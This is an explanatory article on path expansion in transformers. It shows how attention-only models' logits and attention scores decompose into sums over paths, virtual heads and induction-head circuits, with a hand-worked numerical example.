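# Path Expansion of Transformers: Writing the Output as a Sum over Computational Paths

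## What a transformer computes, and what is meant by a path

Path expansion rewrites the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models, as a sum. Each term corresponds to one path through the network, from the input text to the prediction of the next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, use the expansion to split a model into pieces they can examine separately. The expansion is exact for some parts of a transformer and fails for others, so this section describes the parts first.

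### One token on its way through the model

A decoder-only transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes a text and predicts what comes next. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, is a convenient example. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once, and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which rebuilds the model from scratch.

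If each word in "the cat sat on the" is one token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for the last "the" in a table, the embedding matrix $W_E$. It then adds a second vector for the fifth position, because otherwise both occurrences of "the" would start out identical. (Many newer models bring in position later, inside the attention heads.) *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes this sum as the start of the residual stream. The residual stream is a running sum of vectors, kept separately for each token position, that every layer reads from and adds to.

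A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes a normalized copy of the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back. If $x$ is the stream before the layer and LN is layer normalization, then

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x')).$$

Layer normalization keeps a vector's entries at a steady scale. It subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a common newer variant, which divides by the entries' root mean square.

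The MLP first multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_1$, which typically gives a vector with four times as many entries. It then applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix $W_2$ to return to the original length. Including the biases, which are constant vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, the MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. Many large models now use a mixture of experts here, which is a set of MLPs of which only a few run for each token.

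After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives 50,257 numbers called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the model has learned how sentences about cats tend to continue, the logit for "mat" at the fifth position should be fairly high.

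Since each part only ever adds to the stream, its final state is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k\right),$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $L$ the number of layers. For GPT-2 Small that makes one embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs, or 25 vectors at each position. This sum already splits the prediction into parts, but only by the last component that wrote each part. The output of the MLP in layer 9 depends on everything that earlier layers put into the stream, and the sum is silent about where that came from. Path expansion tries to trace it back to the tokens.

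The plain sum is still the standard design. Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) describes it as such, but replaces it with a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, where the weights depend on the input. DeepSeek (2026) widens the stream of its V4 models into several parallel streams and mixes them with a small matrix at every layer. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the weighted mixture in Kimi K3.1 Pro and a four-stream design in Tencent's Hy4, both from November 2026. Path expansion still works for these designs if one records the weights or mixing matrices on a single run and holds them fixed, but a signal that bypasses a layer may arrive rescaled or mixed instead of unchanged. Everything below assumes the plain sum.

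### What an attention head does

Normalization and the MLP act on each position separately, so attention is the only operation that moves information from one token position to another (*Sightline*, 2026), although some hybrid models have other layers that do so too. Without attention, GPT-2 could predict the word after the last "the" only from "the" and its position, and couldn't use earlier words such as "cat".

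An attention head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the stream vector $x_i$ at each position it computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$, which in GPT-2 Small are vectors of only 64 numbers. (From here on $x_i$ means the normalized vector, and biases are left out.) The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ by taking their dot product, which gives a score:

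$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in the query, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small, so the head divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The expression on the right is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of its two vectors when the other is held fixed. The query and key no longer appear separately, and the single QK matrix determines which tokens the head attends to from each token.

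For each position $i$, softmax turns the scores for positions $j \le i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The model excludes later positions because they contain the text it is supposed to predict. The matrix of all the weights is the attention pattern $A$.

The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by $W_O$, which brings it back to 768 numbers. Both multiplications are linear, so they combine into one:

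$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

Suppose a head at the last "the" puts a weight of 0.8 on "cat" and 0.2 on "sat". It then adds $0.8\,W_{OV}x_{\text{cat}} + 0.2\,W_{OV}x_{\text{sat}}$ to the stream at the last position. The OV matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a token, and the attention pattern $A$ determines how much each token contributes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) writes the whole head as $A \otimes W_{OV}$, where $\otimes$ (a tensor product) means that $A$ mixes vectors across positions while $W_{OV}$ acts on each vector by itself.

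This form gives exactly the same output as the original, but it is used for analyzing a model and would be inefficient to run. In GPT-2 Small, an attention head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, with nearly 590,000 entries, while the two matrices multiplied to produce it have about 98,000 entries in total.

It also applies to many newer models in which heads share key and value weights. The gpt-oss models, for instance, have 64 sets of queries in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so several heads use the same $W_K$ and $W_V$. Each head still has its own $W_Q$ and its own part of the output weights, and therefore its own QK and OV matrices.

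### Why the heads of a layer add up

Textbooks usually describe the heads of a layer as joined at the end. The model stacks their results $r_1, r_2, \dots$ into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. But one can cut that matrix into blocks, one block for each head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

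Each head in effect has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the stream. All heads in a layer take the same stream as input, so a head can influence only heads in later layers.

### Multiplying out the layers

The idea of a path needs no more than school algebra:

$$(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab.$$

In the equation $(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab$, each bracket represents a layer. The 1 is the residual stream, which carries the input past the layer unchanged, and the letter is what the layer adds. The left side applies the two layers one after the other. The right side adds up four routes, in which the input skips both layers, goes through only the first, goes through only the second, or goes through both. With $a = 0.5$, $b = -0.2$ and an input of 10, the left side gives $10 \times 1.5 \times 0.8 = 12$. The four routes give 10, 5, −2 and −1, which add up to 12.

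In a transformer the letters stand for matrices, so their order matters ($BA$ means first $A$, then $B$), but the multiplication works the same way. A layer with two heads has the form $1 + a_1 + a_2$, and two such layers give

$$(1 + a_1 + a_2)(1 + b_1 + b_2),$$

which multiplies out to nine terms. One of them is 1, four contain a single head, and four contain a head from each layer, such as $a_1 b_2$. No term contains $a_1 a_2$, because those two heads work side by side.

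A path is a route from the input embedding to the output that, at each layer, either goes through one component or skips the layer. Its order is the number of attention heads it goes through. The direct path runs from the embedding to the unembedding without going through any head or MLP, so its order is zero.

Path expansion relies on linearity, which means that a layer's output for a sum equals the sum of its outputs for each part alone. Attention is linear if the attention weights are held fixed, for example at the values recorded on one run of the model. It is not linear in general, because the weights depend on the stream. The MLP is not linear because it applies a nonlinear function. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns 3 + (−2) into 1, while the parts taken separately give 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

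What is left without linearity can be seen in an earlier paper about image-recognition networks, which have skip connections too. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, unrolled the layers of such a network and likewise defined a path as a choice of which layers to enter and which to skip. With two layers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y$, the output is

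$$y + f_1(y) + f_2\big(y + f_1(y)\big).$$

We can list every route, but two of them enter $f_2$ together, and because $f_2$ is nonlinear, we can't assign each a definite amount of the output. For this reason, the cleanest results on path expansion concern attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers.

### Why anyone wants the expansion

The obvious alternative, examining the residual stream directly, is hard, partly because the stream's 768 coordinates have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match would completely change the numbers in the stream but not the model's behavior. The stream is also crowded, since by their calculation the MLP neurons that have written to it by layer 25 of a 50-layer model outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

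Every path starts and ends at tokens, which have a meaning. The direct path is the matrix $W_U W_E$, a table with a row for each possible next token and a column for each current one. Elhage and colleagues found that it often captures pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". For a path through a single head $h$, the table is $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, and its entries give how much a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token if the head attends to it. The expansion therefore turns a stack of layers into separate terms written in tokens, which a person can inspect one at a time.

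The tables can be read, but they are very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for one head has some 2.5 billion entries. A term that looks important in the expansion may also have little effect when the model runs, so explanations based on paths need to be tested on the model itself.

Ablating a component or path means replacing its signal with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and seeing how the output changes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, mainly uses the value from another input because the model would actually produce it, while it may never produce zero or the average.

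Faithfulness is how closely the model's behaviour is reproduced when only the chosen paths or components carry the real input and the rest are ablated. Mueller and colleagues compute it as

$$\frac{m(\text{chosen parts}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where $m$ is some measure of behaviour, such as the difference between two logits, so that 1 means the chosen parts match the full model on that measure and 0 means they do no better than a model with everything ablated.

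### Where the idea came from

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas first used the path sum for transformers to prove a theorem, in *Attention is not all you need* (March 2021). They wrote the output of a stack of attention layers as a sum over paths, where each path either goes through one head in a layer or skips that layer. They used the sum to show that, without skip connections or MLPs, adding attention layers drives the vectors at all positions towards the same vector, so the output approaches a rank-one matrix. They called the number of heads on a path its length, which later work calls its order. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied the expansion to interpretability. They multiplied out attention-only models of one and two layers, named this step the "path expansion trick", and began to interpret the terms. They credit Dong and colleagues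 with deriving the same structure, and see their own contribution as applying this kind of mathematics to reverse-engineering models. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) still uses path expansion, under that name, to list the connections between the blocks of a small transformer.

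## Expanding the logits of an attention-only transformer

An attention-only transformer consists of an embedding, one or more attention layers, and an unembedding. If we hold the attention patterns fixed, these steps are all linear, so we can multiply them out like the brackets in $(1+a)(1+b)$. We first derive the main formula without biases and layer normalization, then add them back.

### The rule for multiplying two steps

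A head with attention pattern $A$ and OV matrix $W$ turns a stream $x$ into

$$\big((A \otimes W)\,x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j .$$

As before, $A$ moves information between positions and $W$ changes the vector within a position. A step that moves no information between positions has the identity matrix Id in place of $A$, so the embedding is $\text{Id} \otimes W_E$ and the unembedding is $\text{Id} \otimes W_U$.

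Now suppose the stream goes through $A_1 \otimes W_1$ and then through $A_2 \otimes W_2$. After the first step, position $j$ holds $\sum_k (A_1)_{jk} W_1 x_k$. The second step turns this into

$$\sum_j (A_2)_{ij}\, W_2 \Big(\sum_k (A_1)_{jk}\, W_1 x_k\Big) = \sum_k \Big(\sum_j (A_2)_{ij} (A_1)_{jk}\Big)\, W_2 W_1\, x_k .$$

Attention weights are single numbers, so we can move them past the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and collect them in one bracket. That bracket is an entry of the matrix product $A_2 A_1$, which gives the rule

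$$(A_2 \otimes W_2)(A_1 \otimes W_1) = (A_2 A_1) \otimes (W_2 W_1).$$

The mixed-product property lets us multiply the patterns and the weights separately, with the earlier step on the right in each product.

### One layer

A one-layer model is the product of three steps, again from right to left:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

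The Id in the middle bracket stands for the residual stream. Multiplying out with the rule above gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

It may help to see this without the $\otimes$ sign. Write $t_j$ for the one-hot vector of the token at position $j$, which has a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. Then the logits at position $i$ are

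$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j .$$

Multiplying a table by a one-hot vector picks out one column. So the logits after "the cat sat on the" are the column for "the" in the direct path's table plus, for each head, a weighted average of the five words' columns in that head's table.

The direct path moves no information between positions, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. It can therefore represent only bigram statistics, which describe pairs of adjacent tokens. In a model without attention layers, the direct path is the whole model and can at best approximate the log-probability of each next token given the current one. Attention heads, when present, also capture some of these statistics, and Elhage and colleagues describe the direct path as supplying those the heads miss.

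A single-head term involves three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token, and a possible next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram. In one of their examples, the source is "Israel", the current token is "K", and the logit of "nes" goes up. Together, "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Most heads in their one-layer models mainly copy, making the tokens they attend to more likely to appear again.

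The form $A \otimes W$ also explains a mistake these models make. The current token affects how much the head attends to a source token, but not what the head writes from that token. Elhage and colleagues compare this to a function of three tokens that must factor as $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" when it does. This makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, but also "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the tables.

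Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the one-layer expansion on models small enough to read completely. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The vocabulary has 64 tokens, so each table has 4,096 entries. In the head's table, the diagonal entries were on average about 22 higher than the others, so the head copied whatever number it attended to. The direct path had small entries and contributed almost nothing. The head attended far more to larger numbers, so it nearly always copied the maximum, and the models were right 99.9% of the time.

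The split also reduced the computation needed to prove that the models work. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues needed only about $2^{25}$, roughly four million times fewer, because they treated the direct path, the attention scores and the head's output table separately. The proof still guaranteed an accuracy of 95% on average.

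### Two layers and virtual heads

A second layer adds one more bracket:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

Here $h_1$ runs over the heads of the first layer and $h_2$ over those of the second. Multiplied out, this is

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E\big) \;+\; \sum_{h_1, h_2} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big),$$

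where the middle sum covers the heads of both layers. The direct path and the single-head terms look just as they did before. One detail is easy to miss, though. The single-head term of a second-layer head contains only what that head reads from the original embeddings, but its pattern $A^{h_2}$ still comes from the full run and so may depend on what the first layer wrote.

The last sum is new, and each of its terms corresponds to a path through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has the form of an ordinary head, with pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, but isn't a separate head in the model's code.

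*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reaches the same term in ordinary matrix algebra by working out what a second-layer head writes. If $X$ holds the embeddings as columns, the stream entering the second layer is $X + \sum_{h_1} W_{OV}^{h_1} X (A^{h_1})^\top$. The second-layer head applies its own matrices to this sum and writes

$$W_{OV}^{h_2} X (A^{h_2})^\top + \sum_{h_1} W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} X (A^{h_1})^\top (A^{h_2})^\top .$$

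The patterns appear transposed and on the right because the positions now run along the columns. Otherwise the terms are the same as above.

The entry of $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ for positions $i$ and $k$ adds up all the ways to get from $k$ to $i$ with one stop in between. The product is itself a proper attention pattern, because its entries are never negative, no position attends to a later one, and each row sums to one. Dong and colleagues use this last fact in their proof. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. In "the cat sat on the", the first head copies something about "sat" to the position of "on", and the second head copies it from there to the last "the". Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may do this instead. They also speculate about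 more abstract combinations, such as attending to the subject of the previous clause.

A virtual head may move information between positions only once if one of its two heads attends to its own position. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* identifies a head that does this in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small. If this head attended only to its own position, its attention pattern would be Id, and any virtual head combining it with another head would differ from that other head only in its OV matrix, not in its attention pattern.

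Not every pair of heads forms a virtual head that has an effect. In GPT-2 Small, each head reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream. If the second head's value matrix reads nothing from the subspace the first head writes to, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is zero and so is the term. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads mattered little in their small two-layer model, but this result is about one model and doesn't follow from the formula.

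### A worked example

The following model is small enough to calculate by hand. The stream has width 1, so every vector and every weight matrix is a single number. The text has two tokens with embeddings $x = (1, 2)$, and there are two layers with one head each. The patterns are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

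the OV weights are $W_1 = 3$ and $W_2 = -1$, and the unembedding is 1. From the second position, the first head looks only at the first token, while the second head looks at both positions equally.

For the virtual head we need the product of the patterns:

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

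Its OV weight is $-1 \times 3 = -3$. The four terms at position two are then:

| Path | Attention from position two | OV weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| First head only | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Second head only | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 × 1.5 = −1.5 |
| Virtual head | (1, 0) | −3 | −3 × 1 = −3 |

They add up to $2 + 3 - 1.5 - 3 = 0.5$.

The ordinary forward pass goes layer by layer instead. The first head adds $3 \times 1$ at both positions, so the stream changes from $(1, 2)$ to $(4, 5)$. At position two the second head averages these two numbers to get 4.5, multiplies by −1, and adds the result to the stream. That leaves $5 - 4.5 = 0.5$, the same as before. (At position one both methods give 0.)

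The forward pass already splits the output into 2 from the embedding, 3 from the first head and −4.5 from the second. The expansion also splits the −4.5 into −1.5 that the second head computed from the embedding and −3 that it computed from the first head's output. This −3 is two thirds of the second head's contribution, and it exactly cancels the 3 from the first head.

The second head gives half of its attention to position two, but everything the first head wrote there came from the first token. The virtual head therefore attends entirely to the first token, as the second row of $A_2A_1$ shows.

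### Any number of layers

Each further layer multiplies the sum by one more bracket of the form $\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$. Every existing path then either skips the new layer or goes through one of its heads. To write all of this in one line, Dong and colleagues treat skipping as an extra head, number 0, with $A^0 = \text{Id}$ and $W_{OV}^0 = \text{Id}$. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer the expansion becomes

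$$T = \sum_{h_1, \dots, h_L \,\in\, \{0, 1, \dots, H\}} \big(A^{h_L} \cdots A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U\, W_{OV}^{h_L} \cdots W_{OV}^{h_1}\, W_E\big),$$

where $h_1$ is the choice made in the first layer, $h_2$ the choice in the second, and so on. In a 12-layer model, a path through one head in layer 2 and one in layer 9 skips the other ten layers. The ten identity matrices drop out, and what remains is a virtual head built from two real ones. Longer paths give virtual heads built from three or more, and the number of terms rises steeply with depth.

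The weight product in each term depends only on the trained model, so one can calculate it once without running any text, while the pattern product depends on the input. The patterns of different paths are not independent, because each head belongs to many paths.

### The size of the tables

In principle one can now read off what an attention-only model does, but the tables are far too large for this to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ of a single head has 2.5 billion entries. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 24 such tables for its heads, 144 for its virtual heads and one for the direct path. Together, these 169 tables have more than 400 billion entries.

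Each table can be stored compactly because all the information from a source token passes through a value vector of only 64 numbers. This lets us keep the table as a product of two thin matrices, $W_U W_O^h$ and $W_V^h W_E$, with 6.4 million entries between them. But the full table has 2.5 billion numbers, too many for a person to look through. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a large database, where one can fully understand how it works but can't hold all its contents in one's head.

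*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* mostly looks for the largest entries in these tables, but it also tries to summarize whole tables. It uses eigenvalues to detect copying. A positive eigenvalue of a head's table means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. The paper notes that this isn't proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

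Reading one table at a time can also be misleading. If two heads attend to the same token, training can split an effect on the logits between them in many ways, so an entry near zero in one head's table may only mean that another head produces the effect.

### When the sum is exact

The formula gives the model's logits exactly if the model has no MLPs, the attention patterns $A$ come from the same run, and normalization and biases are handled correctly.

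Biases are the easiest to deal with. Suppose a layer adds the same vector $b$ at every position. A later head takes a weighted average over positions, with weights that sum to one, so the average of the copies of $b$ is $b$, and the head writes $W_{OV}b$ at every position. A bias's contribution therefore doesn't depend on the tokens, however many heads it passes through, and Dong and colleagues gather all the biases into one constant term. If the first layer in the worked example had a bias of 0.7, it would raise the stream by 0.7 at both positions, and the second head would subtract 0.7, for a total of zero. Biases in the queries and keys affect only the attention patterns, which we take from the run anyway.

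Most of layer normalization fits into the expansion directly, since subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are linear, and the learned shift is another bias. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on the vector itself. The usual solution is to record the standard deviation at each position and layer and hold it fixed. The division can then be absorbed into the neighbouring terms, and the sum is exact again for that run. The collected biases still form a constant, but it may now differ between positions.

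The expansion also works with position embeddings. If the model adds them to the token embeddings, as GPT-2 does, each path has one part that starts from the token and one that starts from the position. Many newer models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This affects only $A$, so the formula stays the same. The formula fails if the model also rotates the values, as in *RoVE* (García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers, 2026), because what a head writes then depends on how far away the source token is, and no single OV matrix describes the head. *RoVE* repairs the expansion by giving each head a separate term for every distance, which can mean 1,024 terms for one head in a text of 1,024 tokens.

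*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) derives the expansion with diagrams, which make it easier to see where it stops being exact. Each matrix is a shape with one line for each index, and joining two lines means multiplying and summing over the index they share. Only the attention patterns attach to the line for positions, while all the weight matrices attach to the line for the residual stream's dimensions. A virtual head appears as two attention patterns in a row on the position line and two OV matrices in a row on the dimension line.

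Taylor writes the input to the second layer as the original embeddings plus a "perturbation" caused by the first layer, and compares the result to perturbation theory, which physicists use for systems they can't solve directly. They start with a simpler system and add corrections of first order, second order and so on, hoping that the later ones are small. In a transformer, the order of a correction is the number of heads on the path, and later corrections don't have to be smaller. In the worked example, the virtual head's contribution is as large as the first head's and larger than the direct path's. So Taylor treats it as an empirical question whether a few low-order terms explain most of the behaviour.

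Taylor's first version of the expansion does not freeze the second layer's attention patterns. A second-layer head uses the stream for its query, key and value, and each can read either the embeddings or the perturbation. This gives eight combinations, or ten terms with the direct path and the first layer's own output. As Taylor notes, this sum isn't strictly correct. The query and key go through a softmax, and the softmax of a sum is not the sum of the softmaxes. If we freeze the second layer's patterns, only the value is left to split, so the eight combinations become two and the resulting four groups of terms add up exactly.

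### What freezing leaves out

Elhage and colleagues explain freezing the attention patterns as running the model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of having the heads calculate them. The output for the same text doesn't change, but the logits are now a linear function of the tokens, so each token has a definite contribution along each path.

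A frozen expansion may not match the real model when the text changes. If we replace the first token in the worked example, so that $x = (2, 2)$, the frozen model gives $2 + 6 - 2 - 6 = 0$ at position two. The real model might give something else, because the heads might attend elsewhere with a different first token. A frozen expansion describes how information moved through the model on one run, but it does not explain why the heads attended where they did.

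Researchers also accept this limitation when studying much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes the attention patterns and normalization scales of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, replaces its MLPs with an approximation that is easier to interpret, and then draws graphs of how parts of a prompt lead to the output. The paper acknowledges that these graphs show what information moves from one position to another, but not why the model moved it.

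For some prompts, the only interesting question is why the model attended to one word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph with frozen patterns shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word. By examining the attention scores, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads involved attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. They then suppressed the signal marking "Sally" as such a name, but only where those heads calculate their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. An expansion with frozen patterns would have missed this effect,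 since the signal acts only through the pattern.

Results obtained with frozen attention patterns may also fail to carry over from one prompt to another. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines the standard task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Using a method that also explains the attention weights, it traces a separate circuit for every prompt that three language models answered correctly. It finds no single circuit for the task, and the circuits' structure changes systematically with how the prompt is built. Explaining why the attention patterns differ requires expanding the attention scores as well.

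## Expanding the attention scores

A first-layer head can affect the output by writing something that a later head then moves, or by changing where the later head attends. The logit expansion covers only the first effect, and expanding the attention scores covers the second.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, in which an earlier head contributes to a later head's query, key or value, respectively. V-composition produces the virtual attention heads described in the previous section. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern and cannot be reduced to a single head in this way.

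### Multiplying out a score

A head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$ divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, a factor we omit from here on. In the first layer, the stream contains only embeddings, so the score is $t_i^\top W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\, t_j$, which depends only on the two tokens and their positions.

In the second layer, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are each a sum of $1+H$ vectors, namely the embedding and the outputs of the $H$ first-layer heads. The score is linear in each of them, so it multiplies out like $(a+b)(c+d)$ and gives $(1+H)^2$ terms. Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$, which stands for

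$$\sum_{m,n} (A_q)_{im}\,(A_k)_{jn}\; t_m^\top W\, t_n, \qquad W = W_E^\top \big(W_{OV}^{q}\big)^\top W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{k}\, W_E .$$

Here $A_q$ and $W_{OV}^q$ belong to the first-layer head on the query side, and $A_k$ and $W_{OV}^k$ to the one on the key side. If a side uses the embedding directly, its pattern and OV matrix are both Id. Each term needs two patterns because a score belongs to two positions and earlier heads may have moved information to either of them, whereas a term in the logit expansion needs only one because a logit belongs to a single position.

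With 12 heads in the first layer, each second-layer head has 169 terms for its scores:

| Side with a first-layer head | Form | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W | 1 |
| Query side | A_q ⊗ Id ⊗ W | 12 |
| Key side | Id ⊗ A_k ⊗ W | 12 |
| Both | A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W | 144 |

The worked example in the previous section simply assumed a pattern for the second head. Suppose this head calculates its scores instead, with a QK weight of 0.1. The embeddings are still 1 and 2, and the first head still adds 3 at both positions. The scores from position two are then:

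| Side with the first head | Score for position one | Score for position two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Query side | 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Key side | 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Both | 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Multiplying the finished streams, 4 and 5, without the expansion gives the same totals, $0.1 \times 5 \times 4 = 2$ and $0.1 \times 5 \times 5 = 2.5$. The sum is exact as long as the first-layer patterns and the normalization scales come from the same run. In deeper layers, each side can use any path that reaches the layer, so a third-layer head has $169^2 = 28{,}561$ terms.

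### The induction head

Induction heads, the best-known example of K-composition, continue a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "The quick brown fox" and later "the quick brown", an induction head makes "fox" more likely. Taylor uses this example to build such a head by hand.

The circuit starts with a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends from each token to the one before it. At the position of "fox", it writes information about "brown". When the model reaches the second "brown", the induction head in the second layer calculates its query from "brown" itself and compares it with the keys at all positions so far. The term that matters is $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$, where $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the pattern of the previous-token head. Because this pattern puts all its weight on position $j-1$, the sum collapses:

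$$\sum_{n} A^{\text{prev}}_{jn}\; t_i^\top W\, t_n = t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}.$$

The term compares the current token with the token before the source. If $W$ has large entries for pairs of identical tokens, the score is high wherever these two match. The token before "fox" is "brown", so the head attends to "fox". The second "brown" also matches itself, but this would only raise the score of the next position, which doesn't exist yet.

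If the key came from the source token itself, the induction head would attend to the first "brown" and copy "brown". The previous-token head shifts the key by one position, so the induction head instead attends to the word after the first "brown" and copies that.

The OV side then only has to copy. The head reads the embedding of "fox", and its table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ raises the logit of "fox". In the logit expansion, this is a path through a single head. The prediction also depends on the previous-token head, which isn't on this path, so someone who looked only at the logit expansion would miss half of the circuit.

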